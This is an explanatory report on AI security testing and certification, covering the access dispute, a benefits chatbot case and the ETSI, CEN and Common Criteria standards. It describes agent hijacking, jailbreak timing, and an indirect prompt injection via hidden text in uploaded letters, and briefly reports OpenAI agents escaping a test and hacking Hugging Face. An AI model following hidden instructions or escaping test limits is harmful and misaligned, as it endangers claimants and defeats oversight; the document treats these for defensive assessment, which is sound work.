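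The UK institute has measured resistance by how long its staff need to find a general-purpose, or "universal", jailbreak. Between one generation of models and the next, the time rose from minutes to several hours, roughly fortyfold, according to the government's announcement of the trends report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The testers could still bypass the safeguards of every system they tried, and protection varied between companies. A criminal who finds a jailbreak can also share it with people who would not have spent the time to find one themselves.

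The US centre has tested resistance in ways closer to the city's problem. In 2025 it planted malicious instructions in material that AI agents had to read, and found that agents built on DeepSeek's models were much more likely to follow them than agents built on leading American models. The same year it examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI reported that the centre's staff had combined ordinary software flaws with a hijacking of the agent, in an attack that could have let someone control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. A test of the model alone would have missed this attack. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

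### The access dispute of 2026

The UK institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. For almost three years this gap attracted little attention outside the field because the main American developers cooperated. In September 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the report in the Commons, as AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* recounts.

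On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes one explanation: "Because they're American companies". Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story, gives a more practical reason: officials wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. If a model can find unknown flaws in software that American hospitals use, it makes some sense to fix the software first. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

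Accounts differ on how firm the American position was. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, writes that the administration had blocked access by any testing body outside the US, while most other reports describe a request to the developers. The difference matters legally, but it didn't affect the UK institute, which had no right to access the models in either case.

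The administration changed its mind after an interruption that lasted 17 days by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported on 12 October that American developers could again give the institute early access. The same day, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed in a speech at Imperial College London that the institute was evaluating the latest models. According to Muncaster, these included Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

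Narayan also announced measures to protect the country from AI-related threats. The measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) include using frontier models more to find weaknesses in government systems, after two pilots helped find and fix over 1,000. The National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute would work out how to respond when autonomous agents cause a serious incident. To deal with systems that evade human oversight, ministers would consider strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as hospitals and utilities. They also promised to support "AI verification", meaning ways to check developers' claims about how they built and tested a system.

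None of this gave the institute a right to see a model. Narayan told developers "do not release the system" if they could not adequately control the risks, but that was an appeal to their judgement. The government took the same approach on 30 November. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham offers companies the institute's help with independent evaluation and asks them to be transparent. The statement also mentions £500 million for several purposes, including testing frontier AI, and promises that the institute will publish details of new international standards for discussion. The institute would then help write requirements as well as carry out tests, but it still could not enforce those requirements.

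### What the US centre may decide

In July 2026 *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a republished CNBC story, reported that the administration had begun to choose which companies could use the newest models early, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, treated this as a transfer of power from the developers to the government. These interventions could give the impression that the US centre licenses models, but a White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' AI releases. Constantin's account and the official's may both be accurate, since officials can restrict who gets a model early without formally approving its later sale.

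The US government has gone further at least once. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, writes that two of the most capable American models went offline worldwide for 18 days in June because of government action. Some part of the US government can therefore stop a model, but this does not show that the centre can.

The centre's 2025 mandate provides for voluntary agreements, evaluations and help with standards, but gives it no power to demand a model, set a compulsory pass mark or forbid a release. In a September 2026 letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a group of campaign organisations asked the Senate to make independent evaluation mandatory, which suggests that Congress had not yet done so. As of December 2026, it is unclear whether the administration has since given the centre any authority of its own.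 Until a published law or order grants such authority, a buyer should treat the centre's results as evidence from a capable laboratory and should not assume that a model on general sale has passed its tests.

### Should access remain voluntary?

The best argument for voluntary access is that it has worked for most of the UK institute's existence. The testers saw important models early, without waiting for Parliament to define a "frontier model" in a law that might have been out of date by the time it took effect. A cooperative developer can also offer help that would be hard to specify in a statute, such as a version without safeguards or time with the engineer who designed them. If the findings could lead to a ban, the developer's lawyers would probably advise it to supply the minimum. Even the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which wants legislation, says voluntary cooperation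 has made the institute's work possible and wants to protect it.

The committee argues for statutory powers because cooperation cannot guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and the company disagree about a risk. Even if every developer shared every model, the testers might consider a weakness serious while the developer considered it minor. The testers and ministers could try to persuade the company, but the company would decide whether to release the model. The committee therefore treats the lack of a power to restrict or halt deployment as a separate gap from the lack of a right of access.

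Dependence on companies' goodwill may also affect what testers publish, because an institute that needs a company's permission to see its next model has a reason to soften its findings about the current one. No public evidence shows that the UK institute has done this, but a buyer cannot rule it out. A legal right of access would remove most of the incentive. Rishi Sunak, who founded the institute as prime minister, told The Star that companies "can’t be left to mark their own homework".

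Pressure for change began before the dispute with Washington. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, House of Commons, 2026).

A British statute probably would not have prevented the 17-day interruption, though. The committee notes that companies in the United States and China, outside the UK's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. Parliament could still make access a condition of selling in Britain. The EU's AI Act similarly lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model for evaluation and fine a provider that refuses. But an American developer given conflicting instructions by London and Washington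 would probably obey Washington and delay its British release. The law would be more useful against a company that refused access for its own reasons. It would add little for models with published parameters, which the institute can already download and which no order can recall.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude instead that the institute should depend less on early access to a few companies' models. They want it to support British firms that test AI, partly through Inspect, its free evaluation software, which other governments' institutes already use. It could also help set requirements for firms that test AI for critical infrastructure, and the UK Accreditation Service could then check whether firms meet them. They acknowledge that this would go beyond the institute's current remit and need a political decision. It would do little to warn ministers about the next frontier model, but a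 city that needed to check a recruiting tool would have a list of competent laboratories to hire.

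## Setting the scope and choosing the security requirements

Before a laboratory can start work, its client has to decide what the laboratory should examine and which requirements it should apply. A request to "test the chatbot" could mean an afternoon of trying adversarial prompts or several months of reading code.

### A benefits agency's chatbot

Suppose a government agency that pays housing and disability benefits has built a chatbot for its website. Claimants can log in and ask which documents to send or when their next payment is due. The agency's programmers wrote the chatbot's software, but the language model belongs to a supplier and runs on the supplier's computers. The software searches the agency's internal guidance and sends the relevant passages to the model with the claimant's question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. If the question concerns the claimant's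 case, the model can have the software open the case file, which includes letters and forms that the claimant has uploaded. The chatbot cannot change the file. ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) includes a similar case, a local council's chatbot that advises on and handles planning applications.

The agency first decides what the assessment will cover. It includes the chatbot's software, the standing instructions to the model, the collection of guidance, the connection to the case-file system, the logs, and the supplier's model in the version and with the settings that the chatbot uses. It leaves out the training of the model, the supplier's data centres, the website's login service and the case-file system itself. The chatbot depends on all of these, so the agency also writes down what it assumes about them, for example that the login service identifies claimants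 correctly. If a thief logs in with a stolen password, the chatbot will show the thief the victim's file even though it is working as designed. Leaving out the login service is therefore a serious gap unless someone else has assessed it.

The agency next identifies the assets, meaning whatever an attack on the chatbot could harm. The case files contain incomes, medical reports and home addresses, including the addresses of people hiding from violent partners. Some of the guidance may explain how staff choose claims for fraud checks. The agency also has to protect the conversation logs and the digital keys that let the software use the model and open files. It must protect the accuracy of the answers too, because a claimant who reads a wrong deadline may lose a payment.

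Attackers can reach these assets through the chat box, the administrators' accounts, the supplier's updates to the model, and the guidance collection, which dozens of staff may be able to edit. They can also use uploaded letters. The model reads a letter together with the question, so the letter can carry an indirect prompt injection.

Plausible attackers include a man looking for his former partner's address, a caseworker who wants to read a neighbour's file, and a criminal group that hopes to sell thousands of files. A fraudster might also publish a free template letter for housing claims, which claimants would then upload without noticing hidden text that tells the chatbot to ask the reader for bank details. The list affects how hard the assessor should try, since the criminal group may employ programmers, whereas the man looking for his former partner has one account and some patience.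 If the agency leaves out foreign intelligence services, it should record that decision so that nobody later assumes the assessment covered them.

The agency can now write security claims that an assessor could show to be false:

- While one claimant is logged in, the chatbot cannot open anyone else's case file, whatever text it receives.
- Text hidden in an uploaded document gets the chatbot to ask a claimant for money or bank details in no more than one in 100 attempts, in a test with an agreed set of attacks.
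- Each time the chatbot opens a case file, a log records the file, the account and the time, and nobody can alter the record through the chatbot.

As with the recruiting tool, the claim about other people's files can be absolute because program code can enforce it, while the claim about hidden text has to allow some failures. The agency chose the limit of one in 100, and it may not be strict enough. If the fraudster's template reached 5,000 claimants and the chatbot failed at that rate in practice, it would ask about 50 of them for money or bank details. None of the claims covers ordinary mistakes, such as a misquoted deadline, which the agency has to check for separately.

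### What a certificate covers

An assessor can examine an organisation, a cloud service, a product or a model. In an organisation, the assessor looks at how people work, such as who approves a release and what happens after an incident. An assessment of a cloud service may cover the data centres, the operator's access to customers' data and the separation between customers. A product assessment covers a particular version of a piece of software, such as a chatbot as an agency installs it. To assess a model, testers might send hidden instructions directly to it and count how often it follows them.

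A certificate for one of these does not cover the others. Suppose the supplier holds certificates for its management and its cloud service, and its model did well in independent tests. The agency's programmers then connect the chatbot to the case-file system through a single account that can read every file. The certificates and test results are still accurate, but the man looking for his former partner may now be able to get the address. None of the assessors considered that account, because it belongs to the agency.

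Buyers are especially likely to misread certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023. It sets requirements for an "AI management system", which means the policies, responsibilities and procedures by which an organisation manages its AI, not a piece of software. An auditor might check that the supplier assesses the risks of each new model and that a named person can stop a release, but does not have to test the model by attacking it.

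The certificate may also cover less of the organisation than a buyer expects. According to the AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, the certified "organisation" can be a single department, and a new company may be able to obtain a certificate before it is fully operational. TÜV NORD, a German certification company, notes that the scope need not include every AI system a large organisation uses.

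Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, was the first major cloud provider to announce such a certificate, in November 2024. AWS says it covered four services, including Amazon Bedrock, through which customers can use language models. In *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, AWS describes the certificate as covering its AI management process for listed services and warns customers that they are not "automatically certified by association". If the agency used a model through Bedrock, the certificate would give it some confidence in how Amazon manages Bedrock, but none in the account that opens case files. BSI, the UK standards body, makes a similar distinction in *Management System Standard Certification*, which lets certified clients put BSI's mark on their websites, vehicles and business cards, but not on their products.

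Auditing an organisation and testing a system also take different skills. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, point out that a body accredited only to audit management systems is not competent to assess technical systems. ISO/IEC (2025) added rules, ISO/IEC 42006, for bodies that certify organisations under ISO/IEC 42001. These should ensure that the auditors understand AI, but the bodies still certify only the management system.

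Jacobs and colleagues, who work for Germany's accreditation body, nevertheless want assessors to examine the organisation as well as the system. If a system keeps learning, or nobody can fully explain its behaviour, a single inspection is inconclusive because much depends on how the organisation handles changes and surprises. The supplier's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore gives the agency some reason to expect that the supplier will handle next month's update carefully, but the agency needs other evidence that the chatbot currently keeps claimants' files separate.

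### ETSI's baseline requirements

The agency could take its written requirements from EN 304 223, a European standard that ETSI adopted on 8 December 2025. The standard's 13 principles cover an AI system's life from design to disposal. Europe's national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards.

ETSI assigns most of the work to developers, system operators and data custodians. The supplier is a developer because it created the model. The agency is the system operator, and it is also a developer because its programmers built the chatbot. The data custodian, who controls the data's permissions and integrity, might be the department in charge of case files.

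| Phase | Principle | Mainly responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of AI security threats | Developers, operators, data custodians |
| Design | 2. Design for security as well as performance | Developers, operators |
| Design | 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks | Developers, operators |
| Design | 4. Enable human responsibility | Developers, operators |
| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets | Developers, operators, data custodians |
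| Development | 6. Secure the infrastructure | Developers, operators |
| Development | 7. Secure the supply chain | Developers, operators, data custodians |
| Development | 8. Document data, models and prompts | Developers |
| Development | 9. Test and evaluate | Developers, operators |
| Deployment | 10. Communicate with users and other affected people | Nobody named; most provisions address operators |
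| Maintenance | 11. Provide updates, patches and mitigations | Developers, operators |
| Maintenance | 12. Monitor the system's behaviour | Developers, operators |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly | Developers, operators |

Nearly every principle applies to both developers and operators, so the table does not show who does what. The 72 provisions under the principles are more precise. For example, a developer has to test a system before releasing it, and an operator has to test it before deployment, with the developer's support. The agency should still set out the division of work in its contract, since the supplier may disagree about how much support it has to provide.

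Of the 72 provisions, 49 contain a "shall" and the other 23 only a "should", which marks a recommendation, as in the UK code. Some of these recommendations matter a great deal to the agency. An operator "shall" keep logs but only "should" analyse them, so the agency could comply even if nobody read the entries that showed a stranger opening case files. The agency can address this by giving someone the job of reading the log. A developer "should" share its test findings with operators, so the supplier could comply without sending the agency any. The agency can make sharing them compulsory in its contract.

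A "shall" provision can also be hard to check. One provision requires developers and operators to ensure that their systems withstand adversarial attacks, but it does not specify which attacks or how often a system may fail. The agency's claims about the chatbot supply some of that detail, as three other provisions show.

Provision 5.1.2-6 limits an AI system's permissions on other systems to those it needs to function, and requires a risk assessment of them. Giving the agency's chatbot an account that can read every case file would break the provision, even if the model were instructed to open only the right one, because the chatbot never needs more than one claimant's file at a time. ETSI uses the term "excessive agency" for a system that can take actions beyond its intended scope. A better design passes the claimant's login to the case-file system, which then releases only the parts of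 that person's file that the chatbot uses.

An assessor would want evidence of the chatbot's actual permissions, in a list exported from the case-file system with a reason for each. The assessor would also want the risk assessment, the code that checks the login, and records of a test in which someone logged in as one claimant and tried to open another's file. The tester should send some requests straight to the case-file system, because a tester who used only the chatbot could miss that the check was absent if the model happened to refuse.

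Provision 5.2.3-3 requires developers and operators to re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use. Suppose the supplier reports that its model ignored 98% of hidden instructions. The agency would repeat the supplier's tests on the version it plans to use and keep the results, with the date, settings and exact prompts, so that an assessor could repeat some of the tests. The provision does not set a pass mark or specify what the agency should do if it gets 90%. These tests would also not be enough to support the claim about requests for bank details, because the supplier ran them without the chatbot's instructions and documents. The agency would need to test the whole chatbot with hidden text in uploaded letters.

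Provision 5.4.2-1 requires operators to log system and user actions, partly so that they can investigate incidents. For the chatbot, an investigator would need to see the conversations, the passages of guidance and case files that the software sent to the model, and which version of the model answered. To check the log, a tester could use the chatbot for an hour, opening some files and trying to open others, while a colleague tries to reconstruct the session from the log alone. The tester would then try to delete an entry. The log will contain details from case files, so the agency has to protect it as carefully as the files.

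Another assessor might reasonably ask for more or less evidence than this. ETSI planned a companion document, TS 104 216, on how to assess systems against the standard, and EN 304 223 refers to it as if it already existed. However, techUK, the British technology trade association, reported early in 2026 in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* that TS 104 216 was still in development, and ETSI does not appear to have published it by December. ETSI's implementation guide expressly leaves out how to verify conformity. The agency and its assessor therefore have to agree on the evidence for each provision before testing begins. A buyer comparing two suppliers that both claim to comply cannot assume that they had to produce the same evidence.

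### The draft standard for high-risk systems

CEN and CENELEC take a different approach in prEN 18282, their draft of May 2026. The provider starts from the circumstances of its own system and works out which measures it needs. CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry, *prEN 18282*, lists the draft for publication in January 2027.

The circumstances include the system's purpose, its assets and the conditions in which people use it. The provider then looks for AI-specific vulnerabilities and for threats, which are ways someone might exploit them. It uses these to work out the risks, which combine the size of a possible loss with its probability, and decides which are relevant. For the chatbot, the circumstances include a public website that accepts uploads from anyone with an account. The model's failure to separate instructions from data is a vulnerability, and the fraudster's template letter is a threat.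 The agency would estimate the risk from how many claimants might upload the letter and how much each could lose.

The draft then sets out measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and flaws in the model. Under each, it has separate headings for measures that prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control an attack. In the draft, a "control" is a measure that limits or contains the consequences of attacks over time, whereas security specialists often use the word for any safeguard.

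Suppose a criminal breaks into a staff account and edits a page of the chatbot's guidance so that it gives claimants a false telephone number. The agency could prevent this by requiring a second person to approve every edit. It could detect the change by comparing the collection with approved copies each night. It would respond by removing the page from the chatbot's searches, and resolve the attack by restoring the page, securing the account and warning the claimants who had seen the number. As a control, the software could remove from every answer any telephone number not on the agency's list, which would limit the harm before anyone noticed the edit. Working through all five kinds of measure makes the agency decide details in advance, such as who may switch off the chatbot at a weekend.

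The draft covers prompt injection in less detail, although it is probably the agency's main worry. It defines the direct and indirect forms, but covers threats to generative models under a single heading, in about a page at most and without the five-part breakdown. The agency could also use the measures against evasion, because the draft defines evasion broadly enough to include a hidden instruction that changes the chatbot's behaviour.

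Under the draft, a provider may also replace techniques that are "not reasonably attainable" with alternative measures if it can justify them in its technical documentation. This flexibility is justified because defences for AI are developing quickly and some suit only certain kinds of system. The agency, for example, cannot inspect the data on which its supplier trained the model. A strict duty to check all training data for poisoning would rule out most chatbots built on another company's model. Under the draft, the agency could instead test the finished model for backdoors and restrict what the chatbot can open. If a standard required one particular filter, providers might still have to install it years after attackers had learned to get round it.

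The rule's weakness is that the provider both decides what is reasonably attainable and writes the justification. A provider in a hurry could describe an expensive test as unattainable. An independent assessor might reject that claim, but Jacobs and colleagues explain that under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems in areas such as education and employment assess their own systems. If the same procedure applied to the agency's chatbot, the agency would assess its own justifications, because it built the chatbot.

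The harm the rule does will depend on how providers and assessors read it alongside the draft's scope, according to which the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution adequately achieves its goal. If an alternative has to meet the same criteria as the technique it replaces, the provider can choose its method but still has to achieve the result. If a plausible explanation is enough, a provider can avoid the criteria whenever they are inconvenient. A buyer can ask the provider to list every alternative measure, with the reason for it and a test result showing that it achieves the original goal.

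### Choosing between the documents

ETSI's standard is broader than the draft but covers each attack in less depth. It applies to any AI system intended for deployment and includes general duties such as training staff, publishing a policy for reporting vulnerabilities, and planning for incidents. The draft is meant for systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, although other providers may use it, and it is limited to risks specific to AI. It mentions AI management systems only in an annex of recommendations. On data poisoning, ETSI's standard requires checks on data and a record of the sources of public training data, while the draft also has headings for responding to an attack and containing the damage.

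Whether the chatbot counts as high-risk is a legal question. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for benefits. A chatbot that reports payment dates may fall outside that description, but one that advises caseworkers on whom to pay probably fits it. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) describes EN 304 223 as "positioned to support" the Act's cybersecurity provisions, which is weaker than saying that following the standard ensures compliance.

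For a contract signed in December 2026, ETSI's standard is the better choice because its text is final. The agency can still use the draft's five kinds of measure to plan its defences, but it should not make the draft a contractual requirement, because CEN and CENELEC warn that the text may change without notice.

On 14 October, ISO/IEC (2026) published another document, ISO/IEC 27090, which describes security threats to AI systems and how to detect and mitigate them. It offers guidance rather than requirements, so a supplier that advertises a product as "certified to ISO/IEC 27090" should have to explain what was checked. According to ISO27001security's commentary, *ISO/IEC 27090*, the standard covers at least a dozen kinds of attack, with about a page of advice on each. The agency could use this material to check its own list of threats. The commentary also criticises the standard for largely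 disregarding insiders, so an agency that relied on the standard alone might overlook threats such as a caseworker who wants to read a neighbour's file.

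## Product evaluation under the Common Criteria

The Common Criteria, the standard behind the certificates that governments accept from one another, leave much less for the agency and its assessor to agree on than ETSI's standard, which lets them settle the evidence for each provision. A companion document, the Common Evaluation Methodology, divides an evaluation into "work units", which are specific things the evaluator must check and document. Both documents are also international standards, ISO/IEC 15408 and ISO/IEC 18045 respectively. ISO (2026) published the fifth edition of ISO/IEC 15408's first part in May.

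Laboratories have used the Common Criteria since about 2000, mostly for products such as firewalls, operating systems and smartcards. An evaluation takes months or years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to *SoK* (Patel, 2026), in which a former evaluator at an American laboratory studies how evaluations go wrong.

### From the security target to the certificate

The supplier first defines the target of evaluation, the exact product, version and configuration that the laboratory will examine. Everything else belongs to the "operational environment", and the supplier may only make assumptions about it. For example, a firewall's maker might include the firewall's software in the target and assume that the customer keeps the machine in a locked room.

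The supplier then writes a security target, which sets out the threats, the assumptions and the requirements the supplier claims the product meets. Functional requirements cover what the product does, such as recording every login. Assurance requirements cover the evidence the supplier must provide and the checks the evaluators must make. The laboratory judges the product only against the security target, so a supplier can reduce what it has to prove by claiming less.

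A protection profile limits a supplier's freedom to choose the security requirements for its product's evaluation. It is a reusable set of requirements for one type of product, which suppliers can adopt in their security targets. Eurosmart (2026), an association of digital security companies, wrote the smartcard chip profile that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security certified this year. A buyer can compare two chips more easily if both follow the same profile. The American scheme requires "exact conformance", which means every product of a given type must meet the same profile, with nothing added or left out.

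The benefits agency wants the assessment of its chatbot to include the language model. For a Common Criteria evaluation, it would need design documents and test access from the supplier, which might refuse. If the agency left the model out, the certificate would not cover the part that reads hidden text in letters. Patel writes that in ordinary products, an evaluation boundary that is too wide stalls the evaluation because nobody can produce the evidence, and one that is too narrow excludes functions that customers rely on.

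A laboratory licensed by the national scheme then evaluates the product. Its staff read the design documents and check that the security target is consistent. They also examine how the supplier controls versions of the product, delivers it to customers and, at some levels, protects the offices where its programmers work. They install the product by following the supplier's instructions, because customers will have no other guidance. Patel writes that these instructions are sometimes so misleading that evaluators have to reset the device and start again.

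The evaluator then tests the product. If the security target lists twelve ways of encrypting a connection, the evaluator tries each one and may find that only nine work. Much of the testing checks that the product refuses what it should, such as an invalid digital certificate. The evaluator also has to confirm that the product refused for the right reason, since an unrelated error would look much the same.

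For the vulnerability analysis, the evaluators search public sources for known flaws in the product and its components, then devise and try attacks that exploit them. This work is much harder to prescribe than the other tests. As Patel points out, no work unit can specify how to find an unknown flaw, so the result depends on the evaluator's skill, curiosity and remaining time.

The laboratory records its findings in a technical report for the certification body, which issues any certificate along with a certification report summarising the evaluation. The public can read the certification report and the security target, but the technical report stays confidential.

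### What a higher level adds

An evaluation assurance level, or EAL, is a standard package of assurance requirements. There are seven, and each adds to the evidence that the level below it requires.

| Level | Official name | Main addition | Attacker the product must resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | Tests of the product against its specification | Basic |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | An outline of the design and the supplier's own test results | Basic |
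| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Fuller testing and security at the development site | Basic |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Source code and a more detailed design | Enhanced-basic |
| EAL5 | Semiformally designed and tested | A design in a structured notation | Moderate |
| EAL6 | Semiformally verified design and tested | A mathematical model of the security policy | High |
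| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | A mathematical specification and proofs about the design | High |

Evaluators work out the "attack potential" in the last column by giving an attack points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it takes. In version 3.1 of the methodology, up to nine points counts as basic. An attack that a proficient person can carry out within a day, using public information and an ordinary laptop, scores about three. If evaluators find a successful attack within reach of the attacker specified for the chosen level, the product fails until the supplier fixes the weakness. The product can pass with a weakness that only an attacker with a higher attack potential could exploit.

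A higher assurance level gives more evidence for the supplier's claims but does not make the claims broader. A product with two modest security functions could reach EAL4 and still protect its owner from fewer threats than an EAL2 product with broader security functions. Even at the highest levels, where mathematical methods are applied to the specification and design, the standard does not require a proof that the finished program matches them. Suppliers may "augment" a level with individual requirements from a higher level or from outside the packages, and a plus sign on the certificate usually indicates this.

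### The European version

The EU's own scheme based on the Common Criteria, the EUCC, has applied since February 2025. It keeps the evaluation method and mainly changes how authorities supervise evaluations and label the results. Philippe Blot of ENISA explains in ENISA (2025), a collection of interviews about EU certification, that the scheme mostly concerns how to certify a product, and that the agency wanted a smooth transition from an older agreement among European governments.

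EU cybersecurity law defines three levels of assurance: "basic", "substantial" and "high". The EUCC uses only the upper two. Its "substantial" level covers the two least demanding grades of vulnerability analysis, which usually accompany EAL1 to EAL3, and "high" covers the three more demanding ones. A "substantial" certificate therefore does not establish that the product withstood a skilled attacker.

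Laboratories and certification bodies that work at the "high" level need authorisation from their national supervisory authority as well as accreditation. The national authorities review one another. ENISA publishes "state-of-the-art documents" that specify methods and tools for particular types of product, so that laboratories in different countries test the same kind of product in the same way. ANSSI issued France's first EUCC certificates in 2025 (Chambers, *Cybersecurity 2026*, 2026). EUCC certification is voluntary, but it can help a supplier show compliance with other EU laws.

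### How to read a certificate

In February 2026 Sweden certified the Vectra Platform, which monitors an organisation's network traffic and uses AI to detect intruders. Its maker, Vectra AI, can therefore truthfully advertise a certified AI security product. The public evidence is the 17-page *Certification Report Vectra Platform* (2026) from the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security and the 54-page *Vectra Platform Security Target* (2025) from Vectra AI.

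Mariia Bakhtina, a researcher at Masaryk University in Czechia, says in *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it* (Zorz, 2026) that a procurement manager would probably look first for the exact product and version, the assurance level, the evaluated configuration and what is out of scope. Even finding these facts could take a newcomer more than an hour.

Vectra's certificate covers release 9.3.0-13-36. A customer who installs a later release is using a version that the laboratory did not examine.

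The evaluated configuration is also unusual. The platform's sensors send information about network traffic to a central component, the Brain. In this configuration, the Brain must run on particular software in the customer's own data centre, on a network with no internet connection. The sensors must be virtual machines, and administrators must install updates by hand. The certificate does not cover the hardware, cloud or online-update options that Vectra AI also offers.

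The security target lists three threats. An attacker might pose as an administrator or intercept an administrator's session, get past the access controls, or benefit from a malfunction that exposes data or grants someone the wrong permissions. The list does not include an intruder shaping network traffic so that the AI misses it, which is probably the attack that a threat detector's customers would worry about most.

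There are also seven assumptions for the customer to check. For instance, administrators must be honest and trained, and the platform must be in a physically secure place. The customer must also supply good random numbers, because predictable ones could weaken the encryption. Assumptions can remove most of the difficulty from an evaluation. For example, the security of one certified network camera depended on the assumption that attackers could not connect anything to the camera's local network.

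Exclusions are harder to find than assumptions because a component can be inside the boundary without any claim applying to it. The certification report lists "threat detection" as one of the platform's subsystems, but the functional requirements concern logging, encryption, login, administration, start-up checks and a warning banner. None of them concerns how well the AI detects intruders or whether someone can deceive it, so the laboratory could have passed the product without learning either.

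The evaluation level is EAL2, augmented with a requirement that the supplier have a basic procedure for handling flaws. The evaluators reran some of the supplier's tests, added nine of their own, scanned the encrypted connections with an automated tool and sent malicious or malformed input to the web interface. They concluded that the product resisted a basic attacker. These tests are a reasonable check of an administration page, but much less demanding than a sustained attack by experts.

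The certification report does not give an expiry date. *Vectra Platform*, an entry in the sec-certs database maintained by Masaryk University researchers, gives 11 February 2031. The entry also lists a stronger flaw-handling requirement than the official report does, so buyers should use such databases to find documents and then check the details in the originals. The certification report states that the certificate is "not an endorsement of the IT product".

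### What happened to certified products afterwards

The database grew out of *sec-certs*, the largest study of Common Criteria certificates and known vulnerabilities. Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023), also at Masaryk, collected 5,356 certificates from the official Common Criteria website, 1,631 active and 3,725 archived. They converted more than 10,000 accompanying documents to text and wrote software to extract product names, versions, requirements and references to other certificates.

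The researchers then searched the US National Vulnerability Database, which records publicly disclosed flaws and the products they affect, for the certified products. A certificate and a vulnerability record may name the same product differently, so their program checked that the manufacturer and main version number matched and then measured how similar the names were. Two of the researchers checked the results for a random sample of 100 matched certificates and found that 89% of the matches were correct.

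The program matched 684 certificates to product records and found at least one vulnerability for 362 of those certificates. These products had 3,114 distinct vulnerabilities, including many ordinary programming errors, such as writing data past the end of the memory set aside for it. About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after the certification date, which is the source of Bakhtina's figure of "6 in 10".

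That figure excludes smartcards, which make up 32% of all certificates according to *Chain of trust* (2024). The program could match only two vulnerabilities to certified smartcards, affecting 23 certificates. Janovsky and colleagues attribute the low number to the industry usually reporting flaws elsewhere, and they excluded smartcards to avoid treating missing reports as evidence of security.

The 59% figure does not show how many flaws evaluators should have found but missed, because many of the vulnerabilities may have been in functions outside the target of evaluation, which the program could not take into account. Flaws also accumulate in any product that stays in use for years, certified or not. The other 41% do not prove negligence either, because a supplier may have repaired a known flaw in the certified version without changing the version number that the program compared. The study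 had no comparison group of similar uncertified products, so it cannot show whether certification reduces the number of flaws.

The 362 certificates also do not give a reliable estimate of how many certified products have flaws. They are about 7% of all the certificates but more than half of those that the program could match. The 7% figure is too low, because some flaws never reach the vulnerability database and the program missed some products. The higher figure is probably too high, because products often enter the database only after someone has reported a flaw in them. Buyers should still look up a product and its components in a vulnerability database before buying, and again while they use it.

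Janovsky and colleagues also asked whether products with higher assurance levels had fewer vulnerabilities. They used a rank correlation, which is 0 when two quantities are unrelated and −1 when one always falls as the other rises. The correlation between assurance level and number of vulnerabilities was −0.02, too small to distinguish from chance. The correlation between assurance level and average severity was −0.28, so products with higher levels tended to have somewhat less serious vulnerabilities. Stricter evaluation may have reduced the severity, but suppliers may also seek higher levels for products that are simpler or already built with more care.

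The researchers then read 25 updates to certificates of products with known flaws. In one, the supplier had only changed its instructions to have customers keep a vulnerable feature switched off. Another, three years after certification, fixed three vulnerabilities that had been public before the product was certified.

### ROCA and the Estonian identity cards

The vulnerability in 16 of the 23 smartcard certificates was ROCA, which researchers announced in 2017. It was in a cryptographic library made by the German chip manufacturer Infineon. Identity cards and laptops used chips with this library, and some of the chips had certificates at high assurance levels. These chips had been evaluated as resistant to attackers in the "high" category, the most capable that the Common Criteria define.

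The library generated keys for RSA, a widely used method of digital signature. An RSA public key contains a number N, which is the product of two secret primes, p and q. Anyone who can work out p and q from N can sign documents as the card's owner. This is normally impracticable if a chip chooses its primes at random from all those of the right size. To save time, Infineon's library used only primes of the form

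p = k × M + (65537^a mod M)

where M is a fixed product of small primes that an attacker can know, and only k and a vary from one prime to another. This reduced the number of possible primes so much that a known mathematical technique could recover p from N. The discoverers estimated that breaking a common 2,048-bit key would take at most about 100 years on one processor core, a job that a well-funded attacker could spread over thousands of rented computers. The formula also left a pattern in N, so anyone with the public key could tell whether the chip was affected.

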